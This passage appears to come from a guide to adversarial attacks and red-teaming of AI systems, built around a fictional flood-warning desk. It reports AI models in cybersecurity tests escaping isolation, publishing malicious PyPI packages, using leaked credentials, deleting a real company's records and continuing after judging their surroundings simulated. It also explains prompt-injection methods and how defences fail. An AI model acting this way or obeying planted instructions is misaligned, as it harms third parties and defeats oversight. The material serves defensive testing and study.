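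A flood model that takes in a day of readings from the desk's 40 gauges has 3,840 inputs. An intruder with the stolen maintenance password could shift every reading by less than the gauges' normal error. Testers should therefore search for the combination of small shifts that lowers the forecast most. They should also try the frozen and drifting readings that a simpler attacker would produce.

### Changes to files and changes to objects

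The linear calculation assumes that the attacker can set each number exactly, for instance by editing an image file after the camera has saved it. An attacker who can only put things in front of the camera has less control. Printing, distance, glare and camera noise would wipe out most changes as small as 0.01.

Attackers in the physical world therefore tend to use a visible patch, such as a printed sticker, which changes a small part of the image by a large amount. In the linear model, a patch that covers 20 of the 1,000 inputs would have to shift each one by 0.5 to move the score by 5. The attacker is then limited by the patch's size and position rather than by how much each pixel can change.

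Testers can design a patch in software but should then print it and photograph it from several distances and angles and in different light. They should also test an ordinary sticker of the same size, because any sticker hides part of the object. Suppose a detector misses a road sign in 3 of 100 photographs without a sticker, 10 of 100 with an ordinary sticker and 60 of 100 with the designed patch. Covering part of the sign accounts for 7 percentage points of the misses, and the patch's design accounts for another 50. Li and colleagues found that the best vision models were good at identifying objects under ordinary stickers, so testing with only ordinary stickers would not reveal the models' weakness to designed patches.

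The threat model determines which of these tests matters more. Someone would have to break into the flood desk's systems or its supplier's to alter a satellite image digitally, but anyone on the riverbank could tape a patch to a depth marker in a camera's view.

### Adversarial training

The best-studied defence for predictive models is to train them on attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

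min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, and θ stands for the model's internal numbers. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Throughout training, the software repeatedly attacks the current model and adjusts θ so that the model classifies the altered examples correctly. This takes much more computing than ordinary training.

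If the loss stays low for every change in S, no allowed attack can succeed, but the software can't check every change. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps towards a higher loss and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the allowed range. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and reached similar losses nearly every time. From these results, which are good evidence but not proof, they conjectured that other attacks using the same kind of information would do little better.

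Certified defences offer a proof, but only against changes up to a certain size. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. A distance is calculated from the votes, and with high statistical confidence, no change to the input within that distance can alter the answer. The proof does not cover larger changes, such as a patch, and classifying all those copies takes time.

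Robustness has improved a lot on the standard tests. In 2017, the best model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, got 46% right under their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from 2018–2024. Among those tested on the same photographs with each colour value changed by at most 8/255 of its range, the most robust got 75% right under a standard set of attacks. That is still well below the accuracy possible on unaltered photographs, which can exceed 99%.

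Bunzel also measured what the models had given up. The averages were:

| Images | Largest allowed change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 87% | 53% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 over the whole image | 92% | 76% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 67% | 32% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 73% | 47% | 8.5 points |

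The last column compares each model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. Only about half of the models had an exact match, and using those alone reduces the CIFAR-100 drop to 14.0 points. The study's larger headline figures, of up to 29.5 points, compare the robust models with the best ordinary model of any design, so they include differences unrelated to adversarial training.

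Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Take the first row of the table, and assume that the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. If a share q of images are attacks, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

53.4q > 7.6(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 12%. Few systems face that many attacks. But if an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 1.4%.

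Developers have often overestimated their own defences. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks, most were over 10 points less robust than reported. Bunzel's figures come from those same four attacks, so they should be less inflated, but they cover only one kind of change at a time. *Auto-ART* also cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across those attacks, accuracy was below random guessing.

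### Why a language model can obey a document

*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against AI agents, divides a language model's input into three parts: the developer's instructions, the user's message, and data such as web pages and emails. The model should follow the first two and treat the data as material to work on. But the software joins all three into one stream of text, and the model predicts its next words from all of it.

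At the flood desk, the developer has instructed the model to list every flooded place. The duty officer asks for the noon briefing, and the software adds 30 local reports. One comes from a web page where the hoaxer has written a request to leave out a certain village, in white text on a white background. Visitors don't see the request, but the software extracts the text without its colour. The model has learned from millions of examples to follow such requests, and it may follow this one.

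Software can put a label before each report, but the label is also text. Training makes a model usually follow such labels but doesn't guarantee that it will. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Ordinary language models have no separate channel for data.

A system that only reads and writes text is also at risk, although an agent that can send email or spend money is a more obvious target. The Decoder notes that text written by attackers has already misled OpenAI's Deep Research, which reads web pages and writes reports.

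### Tampered summaries that look normal

The hoaxer's briefing could have the usual headings, tone and citations, and every sentence in it could be true, but it would omit one village. Checking each claim against its source would not reveal the omission, so it is harder to notice than a false fact in a retrieved page.

Checking the format of the output doesn't help much either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the user asked a model for one kind of classification and planted text got it to perform another. The answers were still in the format the user expected. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

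Testers therefore need a list of the facts that a correct briefing must contain. They can run the same 30 reports many times, with and without the planted instruction, and count how often each fact is missing. If the village is missing from 2 of 50 briefings without the instruction and 17 of 50 with it, the instruction has raised the omission rate from 4% to 34%. A third set of runs, with a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place, shows whether extra text alone causes omissions.

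### Defences against hidden instructions

Developers can train the model to ignore embedded commands, filter suspicious text, separate trusted from untrusted text, or limit what the system may do after it processes untrusted text.

| Defence | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None; makes known kinds of attack less likely to work | Retraining; the model may ignore genuine instructions that it should report |
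| Filter | None; blocks text that resembles known attacks | Honest text removed by mistake |
| Labels around untrusted text | None | Very little |
| Separate processing of each source | One source cannot change how the system handles another, if only fixed kinds of data pass between steps | More model calls; lost detail |
| Limits on actions | The system cannot take a blocked action, if the code is correct | Lost functions; requests for approval |

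Training works much as it does for images. Developers show the model documents with embedded commands and reward it for continuing the user's task. Adding more examples can fail to help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a case in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. Emergency data are also difficult because genuine notices are full of commands such as "leave now". The flood model should pass these on to the officer without obeying them or leaving them out.

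A filter is easy to add because it leaves the main model unchanged. But when attacks are rare, most of the reports it flags can be honest. Suppose the flood desk receives 2,000 reports in a day, and four contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 75% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest reports stops three attacks, misses one and flags about 20 honest reports. If the software deletes everything flagged, it may delete a true report of flooding, which is the worst failure for the desk. Sending flagged reports to an analyst avoids this but adds to the analysts' queue.

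OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives another reason to doubt filters. The most effective attacks now resemble the lies that fraudsters tell office workers, with a plausible business reason for each request. Detecting one is as hard as detecting any other lie, and a filter often lacks the context to do it. The article's example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that misled ChatGPT in half of the tests.

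Some methods separate trusted text from untrusted text only by adding to the prompt. Spotlighting puts special markers between the two, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both take little effort to add, but the model can still ignore them.

Ordinary software can enforce a stricter separation. The flood desk could give the model one report at a time and accept only a place from a fixed list, a water depth and a time. Code would then combine the records and check that every flooded place appears in the briefing. An instruction hidden in one report could not remove another report. It could still falsify its own report's record, but the hoaxer could do that anyway by lying. The records have to exclude free text, which could carry the instruction to the next step. The desk would pay for 30 model calls instead of one and lose details that don't fit the form,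 such as which bridge is safe.

Developers limit an agent's actions because they assume that some attacks will succeed. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds per customer because callers will sometimes deceive the worker. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that can do harm, so developers can block the combination. For example, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check either shows the user the information and requires confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

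The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that the way an agent stores memories, gets permission to use tools and delegates tasks can contain an attack or make it worse. At the flood desk, the language model should have no way to issue a public warning itself.

However, these limits do little to protect a summary. The hoaxer only needs to change the briefing, which the language model is allowed to write. Even if a desk had blocked every dangerous action, its duty officer could still get a briefing that leaves out the flooded village.

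### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test runs the same attacks against every system. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence, sees how the system responds and revises the attack. *AutoPI* notes that most published success rates for prompt injection still come from fixed tests.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from automated methods that improved them over many rounds and from more than 500 people in an online competition. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

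| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added wording or markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three; 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

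Fixed attacks on the same benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

These rates don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues used plenty of computing power and, for the filters, let the attack program see the filter's confidence score. The hoaxer at the flood desk has neither advantage. The rows are also hard to compare, because the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure, and RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around the developer's rules. The study does establish that the near-zero rates did not measure security against a capable attacker.

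*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar result from an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, whose adapted attacks beat eight defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues for combining checks that work in different ways and rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. That could still help, because the filters that Nasr and colleagues combined were similar to one another and probably shared weaknesses.

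A system can also have a low attack success rate because it has stopped being useful. *MINE* (2026) tested several defences on questions about documents, using an attack designed to get past its own method. Two of the rival defences, INDIRECT-PIA and MELON, had low attack success rates only because they threw away the document needed to answer the question. Their accuracy on one set of questions was 6% and 10%. Simple reminders to ignore embedded commands kept the document but let 61–80% of attacks through. *MINE* reports that only its own method was usable, but that method was tested against only one adapted attack, which its own designers wrote.

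### Checks in ordinary code

Defences that don't depend on a model's judgement have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker, which revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds, to run more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups. The attacker tried to extract secrets that the researchers had given the model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

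That result doesn't transfer easily to the flood desk. Code can look for a secret because the developer knows what it is, but finding a missing village requires another source, such as the separate records of each report, to establish which villages should be there.

Stronger tests may also weaken confidence in systems that limit what an agent can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for such systems, including CaMeL and Progent, which check an agent's proposed actions instead of trying to recognise bad text. The attacker knows the policy and tries to make untrusted data look trusted and to persuade users to approve harmful actions. In June 2026 the paper described the outcome of a strong attack like this as still unknown. The test also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete and how often it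 asks for approval.

### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that sell agents broadly accept the criticism of fixed tests. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection against AI browsers might never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to produce automated attackers that look for weaknesses before outsiders do. OpenAI then trained a new version of its browser agent against the attacks these attackers found.

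The attack success rates Anthropic has published vary widely with the setting. In a November 2025 test of its browser agent, about 1% of attacks succeeded when the attacker tried and combined many known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

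Later models did much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives results for 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. The figures below are for models that reason before answering. "Probes" are filters that inspect the results of an agent's tool calls before the model acts on them.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
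|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 with probes | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

An attacker with one attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.56% of the time, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.56% chance, at least one would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰ = 67%), so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Developers should look at what those scenarios have in common before trying to lower the average success rate.

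Anthropic describes the test as generous to the attacker, who could practise on the same scenarios. Real attackers usually can't, and repeated attempts may give them away. But the attack program in the coding test had practised against earlier models, and one that adapted to Opus 5 itself might have found more weaknesses. In tests on a graphical interface, Anthropic let the attacker adapt to Opus 5 directly, and the attacker succeeded in one of 14 scenarios.

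The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, that result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. The model also did better than its rivals on a fixed set of attacks from a public competition. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

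Attackers in the competition tried to make agents leak data, destroy files or move money. A model that resists those attacks may still follow a request to leave one village out of a summary. The flood desk therefore needs its own paired tests for omissions, and should repeat them whenever its supplier changes the model or the filter.

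## Running a red-team exercise and reading its results

A red-team exercise organises attacks like these into a project with a team, rules and a budget. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using "red teams" to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems.

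### The team and its access

| Attackers | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Know the system and can start at once | Share the designers' assumptions |
| Outside experts | Know attacks the developers have not seen | Need time to learn the system |
| The public | Many people with different ideas | Uneven effort; unsuitable for confidential systems |
| Automated attackers | Thousands of attempts, repeatable after every change | May miss attacks unlike those they trained on |

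A mixed team is usually best. The flood desk might use a duty officer, who knows which omissions would mislead a colleague, along with an outside specialist in prompt injection and an automated attacker that adapts to the defences. Adaptation matters because Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks make defences look too strong. The team also needs a fluent speaker of each of the region's two languages. Majumdar and colleagues note that most red-teaming is done in English and few red-teamers know much about law, history or culture.

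The red team should have the same access as the attacker in the threat model. The desk's hoaxer can publish reports and read past briefings, so the main test should allow only that. A second test could also give the team the language model's instructions, which would partly make up for the team having a week when the hoaxer might have months. The desk should report the two results separately. A failed attack is more reassuring if the team had the instructions. If the team succeeds only with the instructions, it should try the same attack with only the hoaxer's access.

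### Rules and budget

The written rules should list the systems the team may attack, the methods it may use and the people who can stop the exercise. They should also cover what the team should do if it finds residents' personal data or a flaw too serious to leave until the final report.

The number of tries a red team gets per target should reflect the effort a real attacker could make. Suppose the desk issues four briefings a day, and the hoaxer plants one report before each. The hoaxer then gets 28 tries in a week, so a red team with 28 tries per target imitates a week-long campaign, and one with 200 imitates a campaign of about seven weeks.

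The team should decide in advance when to stop. If it stops at the first success and divides one by the number of tries, it will overstate the success rate on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high figure. Making every planned attempt, even after a success, avoids this.

### Containing the test

The team should attack a copy of the system that cannot affect anything real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside company had built all the tests. The model's task in each test was to find a secret on a fictional target's computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which computers the model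 was allowed to attack.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the main public repository for Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's and deleted some of its records.

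Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Before an exercise, testers should therefore check the isolation by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. Isolation can also fail under attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

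Some tests need a live internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Such a test needs an explicit list of permitted targets and software that cuts the connection if the model tries to reach anything else. A person can't watch continuously, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The model also needs a way to end the task. In one incident, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

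### Defining success

Suppose the red team tries to make the briefing omit a flooded village. If the briefing names the parish but not the village, graders may disagree about whether the attempt succeeded. Two graders should therefore mark the same sample of attempts separately, then revise the definition of success to settle any cases they marked differently.

The percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement when successes are rare. Suppose the graders mark 200 attempts and each counts ten successes, but they have only four in common. They agree on 188 of the 200 attempts, or 94%, because most are obvious failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

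κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each picked 5% of attempts at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). These graders agreed 94% of the time, so κ is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is low enough that the definition they were grading against needs more work.

The definition should also exclude failures that happen without an attack. In an earlier example, the language model left the village out of 4% of briefings when nobody had planted an instruction. A team with 50 tries would see at least one omission 87% of the time (1 − 0.96⁵⁰), even if its attack did nothing. The desk could count an attack as successful only if the village is missing from at least five of ten reruns, which would almost never happen by chance.

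Published research can also mistake the effect of repeated tries for the effect of an attack method. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 supposedly harmful questions from a study of 17 methods for getting around a model's restrictions. They put each question to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, 50 times, using none of the methods but a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the questions, the grader counted at least one answer as harmful. The best method in the original study scored 88% with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but most of that method's apparent success could have come from repetition.

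### Errors by the grader

A team that makes thousands of attempts will probably need an AI grader. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes the grader recognises and f is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, then

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose 1% of attacks on the flood desk succeed, and the grader records a success for 90% of the attacks that succeed (t) and 5% of those that fail (f). The measured success rate is then 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85%, so most of the recorded successes are false. If people check a random sample of both verdicts, the desk can estimate t and f and calculate the true success rate, α = (measured rate − f)/(t − f).

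Grading errors can also make equally secure systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed 50% of the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the grader makes a different mix of errors on each. This can happen with real models. The developers of one attack noticed that their graders often mistook a safe response typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

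### Searching and recording

People are good at finding new kinds of attack, and programs can then produce many variations on them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which one participant wrote a template that presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The flood desk's human attackers could spend the first day looking for such ideas, and the automated attacker could then try hundreds of versions of each.

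The team should record failed attempts as well as successes, since a success rate needs both. For each attempt, the record should include the full input and output, the model version, the settings, the active filters and the grader's verdict. Settings are easy to get wrong. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, also tests models for Anthropic, and it found that some tests labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering. In July 2026, Anthropic had reported a 0.39% success rate in that setting for attacks on Claude Opus 5 when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. With the setting corrected, the rate was 3.57%, as Anthropic reported in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

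The record should also include enough detail to repeat each successful attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran such attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. An attack that works in one of ten reruns still reveals a weakness, but a less urgent one than an attack that works every time.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan ran two large competitions that show how much a success rate depends on the rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, held in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make AI agents break their instructions in 44 simulated jobs, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. AI graders judged the attempts, and government experts settled appeals.

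In a direct attack, the participant talked to the agent as its user. In an indirect attack, the instructions were hidden in material such as log files. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. Indirect attacks did better on every goal the two kinds shared, so their partly different goals do not explain the gap. Indirect attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time at extracting confidential data, compared with 7.8% for direct attacks, and 36.8% of the time at causing forbidden actions, compared with 4.2%.

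TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a gap in the same direction for a newer model. Direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Testing the flood desk's language model only through its chat window could therefore badly understate the risk from planted reports.

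The second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, covered only indirect attacks. Participants usually had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from its user. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing email and had to make the assistant mark an important deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. This closely resembles the hoaxer's attack on the flood briefing.

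Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI grader scored how well the agent's reply hid the attack. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the software check, and two used only the AI grader. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors.

| | 2025 challenge | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
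| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success means | Breaking the agent's instructions | Causing harm and, in most scenarios, hiding it |
| Rate is a share of | User sessions | Chats |

### Why the rates are not comparable

The 2025 and 2026 exercises used different models, scenarios, participants and definitions of success, so the drop in success rate from 27.1% to at most 8.5% doesn't mean that agents had become three times as secure. In 2026, an attack succeeded only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Without the requirement to hide it, Gemini's rate would have roughly doubled. Opus 4.5's would have roughly quadrupled, because it hid the action in only 24% of the cases where it took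 it.

The success rates also have different denominators. The 2025 challenge divided successes by user sessions, for an overall rate of 12.7%. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts instead gives 3.4%. In 2026, participants could try an attack in several chats before submitting one for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all chats but 12.8% of submissions.

Neither competition measured how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. In the 2026 competition, participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas real attackers usually know much less. The organisers also asked the companies to switch off their protective filters. But participants could not adapt their attacks to an agent's replies over several steps, and being able to do so might have helped them. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an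 upper bound for one-step attacks of this kind. That bound holds only for the participants' level of skill, and a small number of participants had a large influence on the results.

How often harm occurs also depends on how many attacks there are. If four reports a day contain hidden instructions, a 0.5% success rate means one tampered briefing about every 50 days, and an 8.5% rate means one about every three days. The desk can't learn from a competition whether to expect four such reports a day or four a year.

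The ranking of models within the 2026 competition is better evidence than the rates, because the organisers hid the models' names and most models faced a similar number of participants. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the tested attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

### Repeated attempts

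If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A low success rate can be serious if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one success. At 8.5% per attempt, ten attempts have a 59% chance.

The formula also shows why testers must allow each method the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study counted its own attack as successful if the best of 392 answers was harmful, but judged the rival on one answer. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

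However, real attempts are rarely independent. Some targets are much easier than others, so successes cluster. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine. The average is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, not the 39% expected if attempts were independent.

The successes against Opus 5 in Anthropic's July coding test were clustered in this way. The clustering was even stronger when the model operated a computer. There, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, whereas the formula predicts successes in about nine. At the single-attempt rate VentureBeat gave for the older Opus 4.6, about eight independent attempts would have achieved as much as the attacker did in 200.

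Other kinds of dependence help the attacker, who may learn from failures and make better attempts later. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models came faster after thousands of attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a strategy that worked. In real use, the defender may learn too. If the flood desk blocks a website after three strange reports, the hoaxer's fourth is much less likely to succeed.

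Measuring the results of repeated attempts is therefore better than calculating them. The desk could report the share of scenarios in which the team succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 tries.

Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 prompt injection attempts all failed. If these had been independent attempts from one unchanging group of attackers, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. But Willison points out that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

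### Fixing the weaknesses and attacking again

Each finding needs an owner and a deadline, and each fix needs to be retested. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also recommends repeating the whole exercise, especially after changes to the system's structure.

Anthropic's 2026 results for coding agents show that repeating the old attacks is not enough. The low July rates for Opus 5 came from tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. In September, Anthropic published new results for the same 40 scenarios, using both that attacker and a stronger version.

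| Model and test | Successful attempts without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, September, older attacker | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Opus 5, September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% |

Against the older attacker, the rate for the same model rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, probably mainly because the September test also included part of the surrounding product. When a security filter blocks a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead, and it gave 57% of the answers recorded under Opus 5's name.

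The stronger attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in all 40 scenarios, even with probes. Anthropic regards this as a useful stress test rather than a realistic threat. Still, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was largely against one attacker. The probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate by about four-fifths, which is useful but leaves a determined attacker with a good chance of succeeding.

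The results for browser agents held up better. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions. In September the figures were 7 of 110 and none. But the browser test used attacks first developed against Opus 4.7 and did not include Gray Swan's stronger attacker. A stronger attacker might raise the attack success rate for browser agents, as it did for coding.

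Benchmarks built from past attacks also change. On one based on Gray Swan's competitions, the chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. But in that time the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test began to include answers from substitute models, so the rise doesn't mean that Opus 5 itself became weaker.

### Testing more than the model

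Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has become too narrow. Red-teaming began as a way to question plans, including whether to go ahead with them, but AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in models they have already built. They often neglect insiders, users, and the way the organisation makes decisions.

Anthropic's September results support part of this criticism. In the coding test, the stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts on Fable 5.1. Every success came through an answer from the substitute model, Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have been easier, since a filter decided which ones to pass to Opus 4.8. But a test of Fable 5.1 alone would not have shown that attacks could succeed through the substitute model.

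There are also good reasons to test a model separately. Dziemian and colleagues wanted to compare models, and different filters would have obscured the differences between them. Tests of a model are also easy to repeat, while a test of an organisation takes up the time of the people who run it. An agency can test the model every time its supplier changes it, and test the organisation once or twice a year.

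In its yearly exercise, the flood desk could give a duty officer a tampered briefing at 3 a.m. to see whether the officer compares it with the gauge readings, who can withdraw a false warning, and whether the supplier answers the phone. The red team should include someone playing an insider as well as someone playing a hoaxer. Before the desk buys another AI system, the same people could ask what it would do that the water-level rules and a telephone could not.

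### The lack of common standards

There is no agreement on what a red-team exercise must cover or how to judge it, so a company can truthfully say it red-teamed a product after two employees spent an afternoon testing it. Majumdar and colleagues warn that some exercises may be more for show than for reducing risk.

Even published tests can define harm poorly. One study reported that attacks got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to break OpenAI's rules on political activities more than 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the study's ten questions on those rules and judged that answering one would clearly break them, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high "success rate" on such questions may mean only that the models gave harmless answers.

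Not every exercise needs a rate, however. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can serve as an "existence proof". If the team can reliably remove a flooded village from the briefing, the desk has something to fix. Standards matter most when someone wants to compare two products or claim that one has improved. A buyer should then ask for the attackers' goals and access, the number of tries, the filters in use, and the grader's error rates for each product, because a supplier's "0.5%" is close to meaningless without them.

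### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test. If it becomes more careful, the exercise will understate the risk. It can also become less careful. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and continued the attack despite considerable evidence that they were real.

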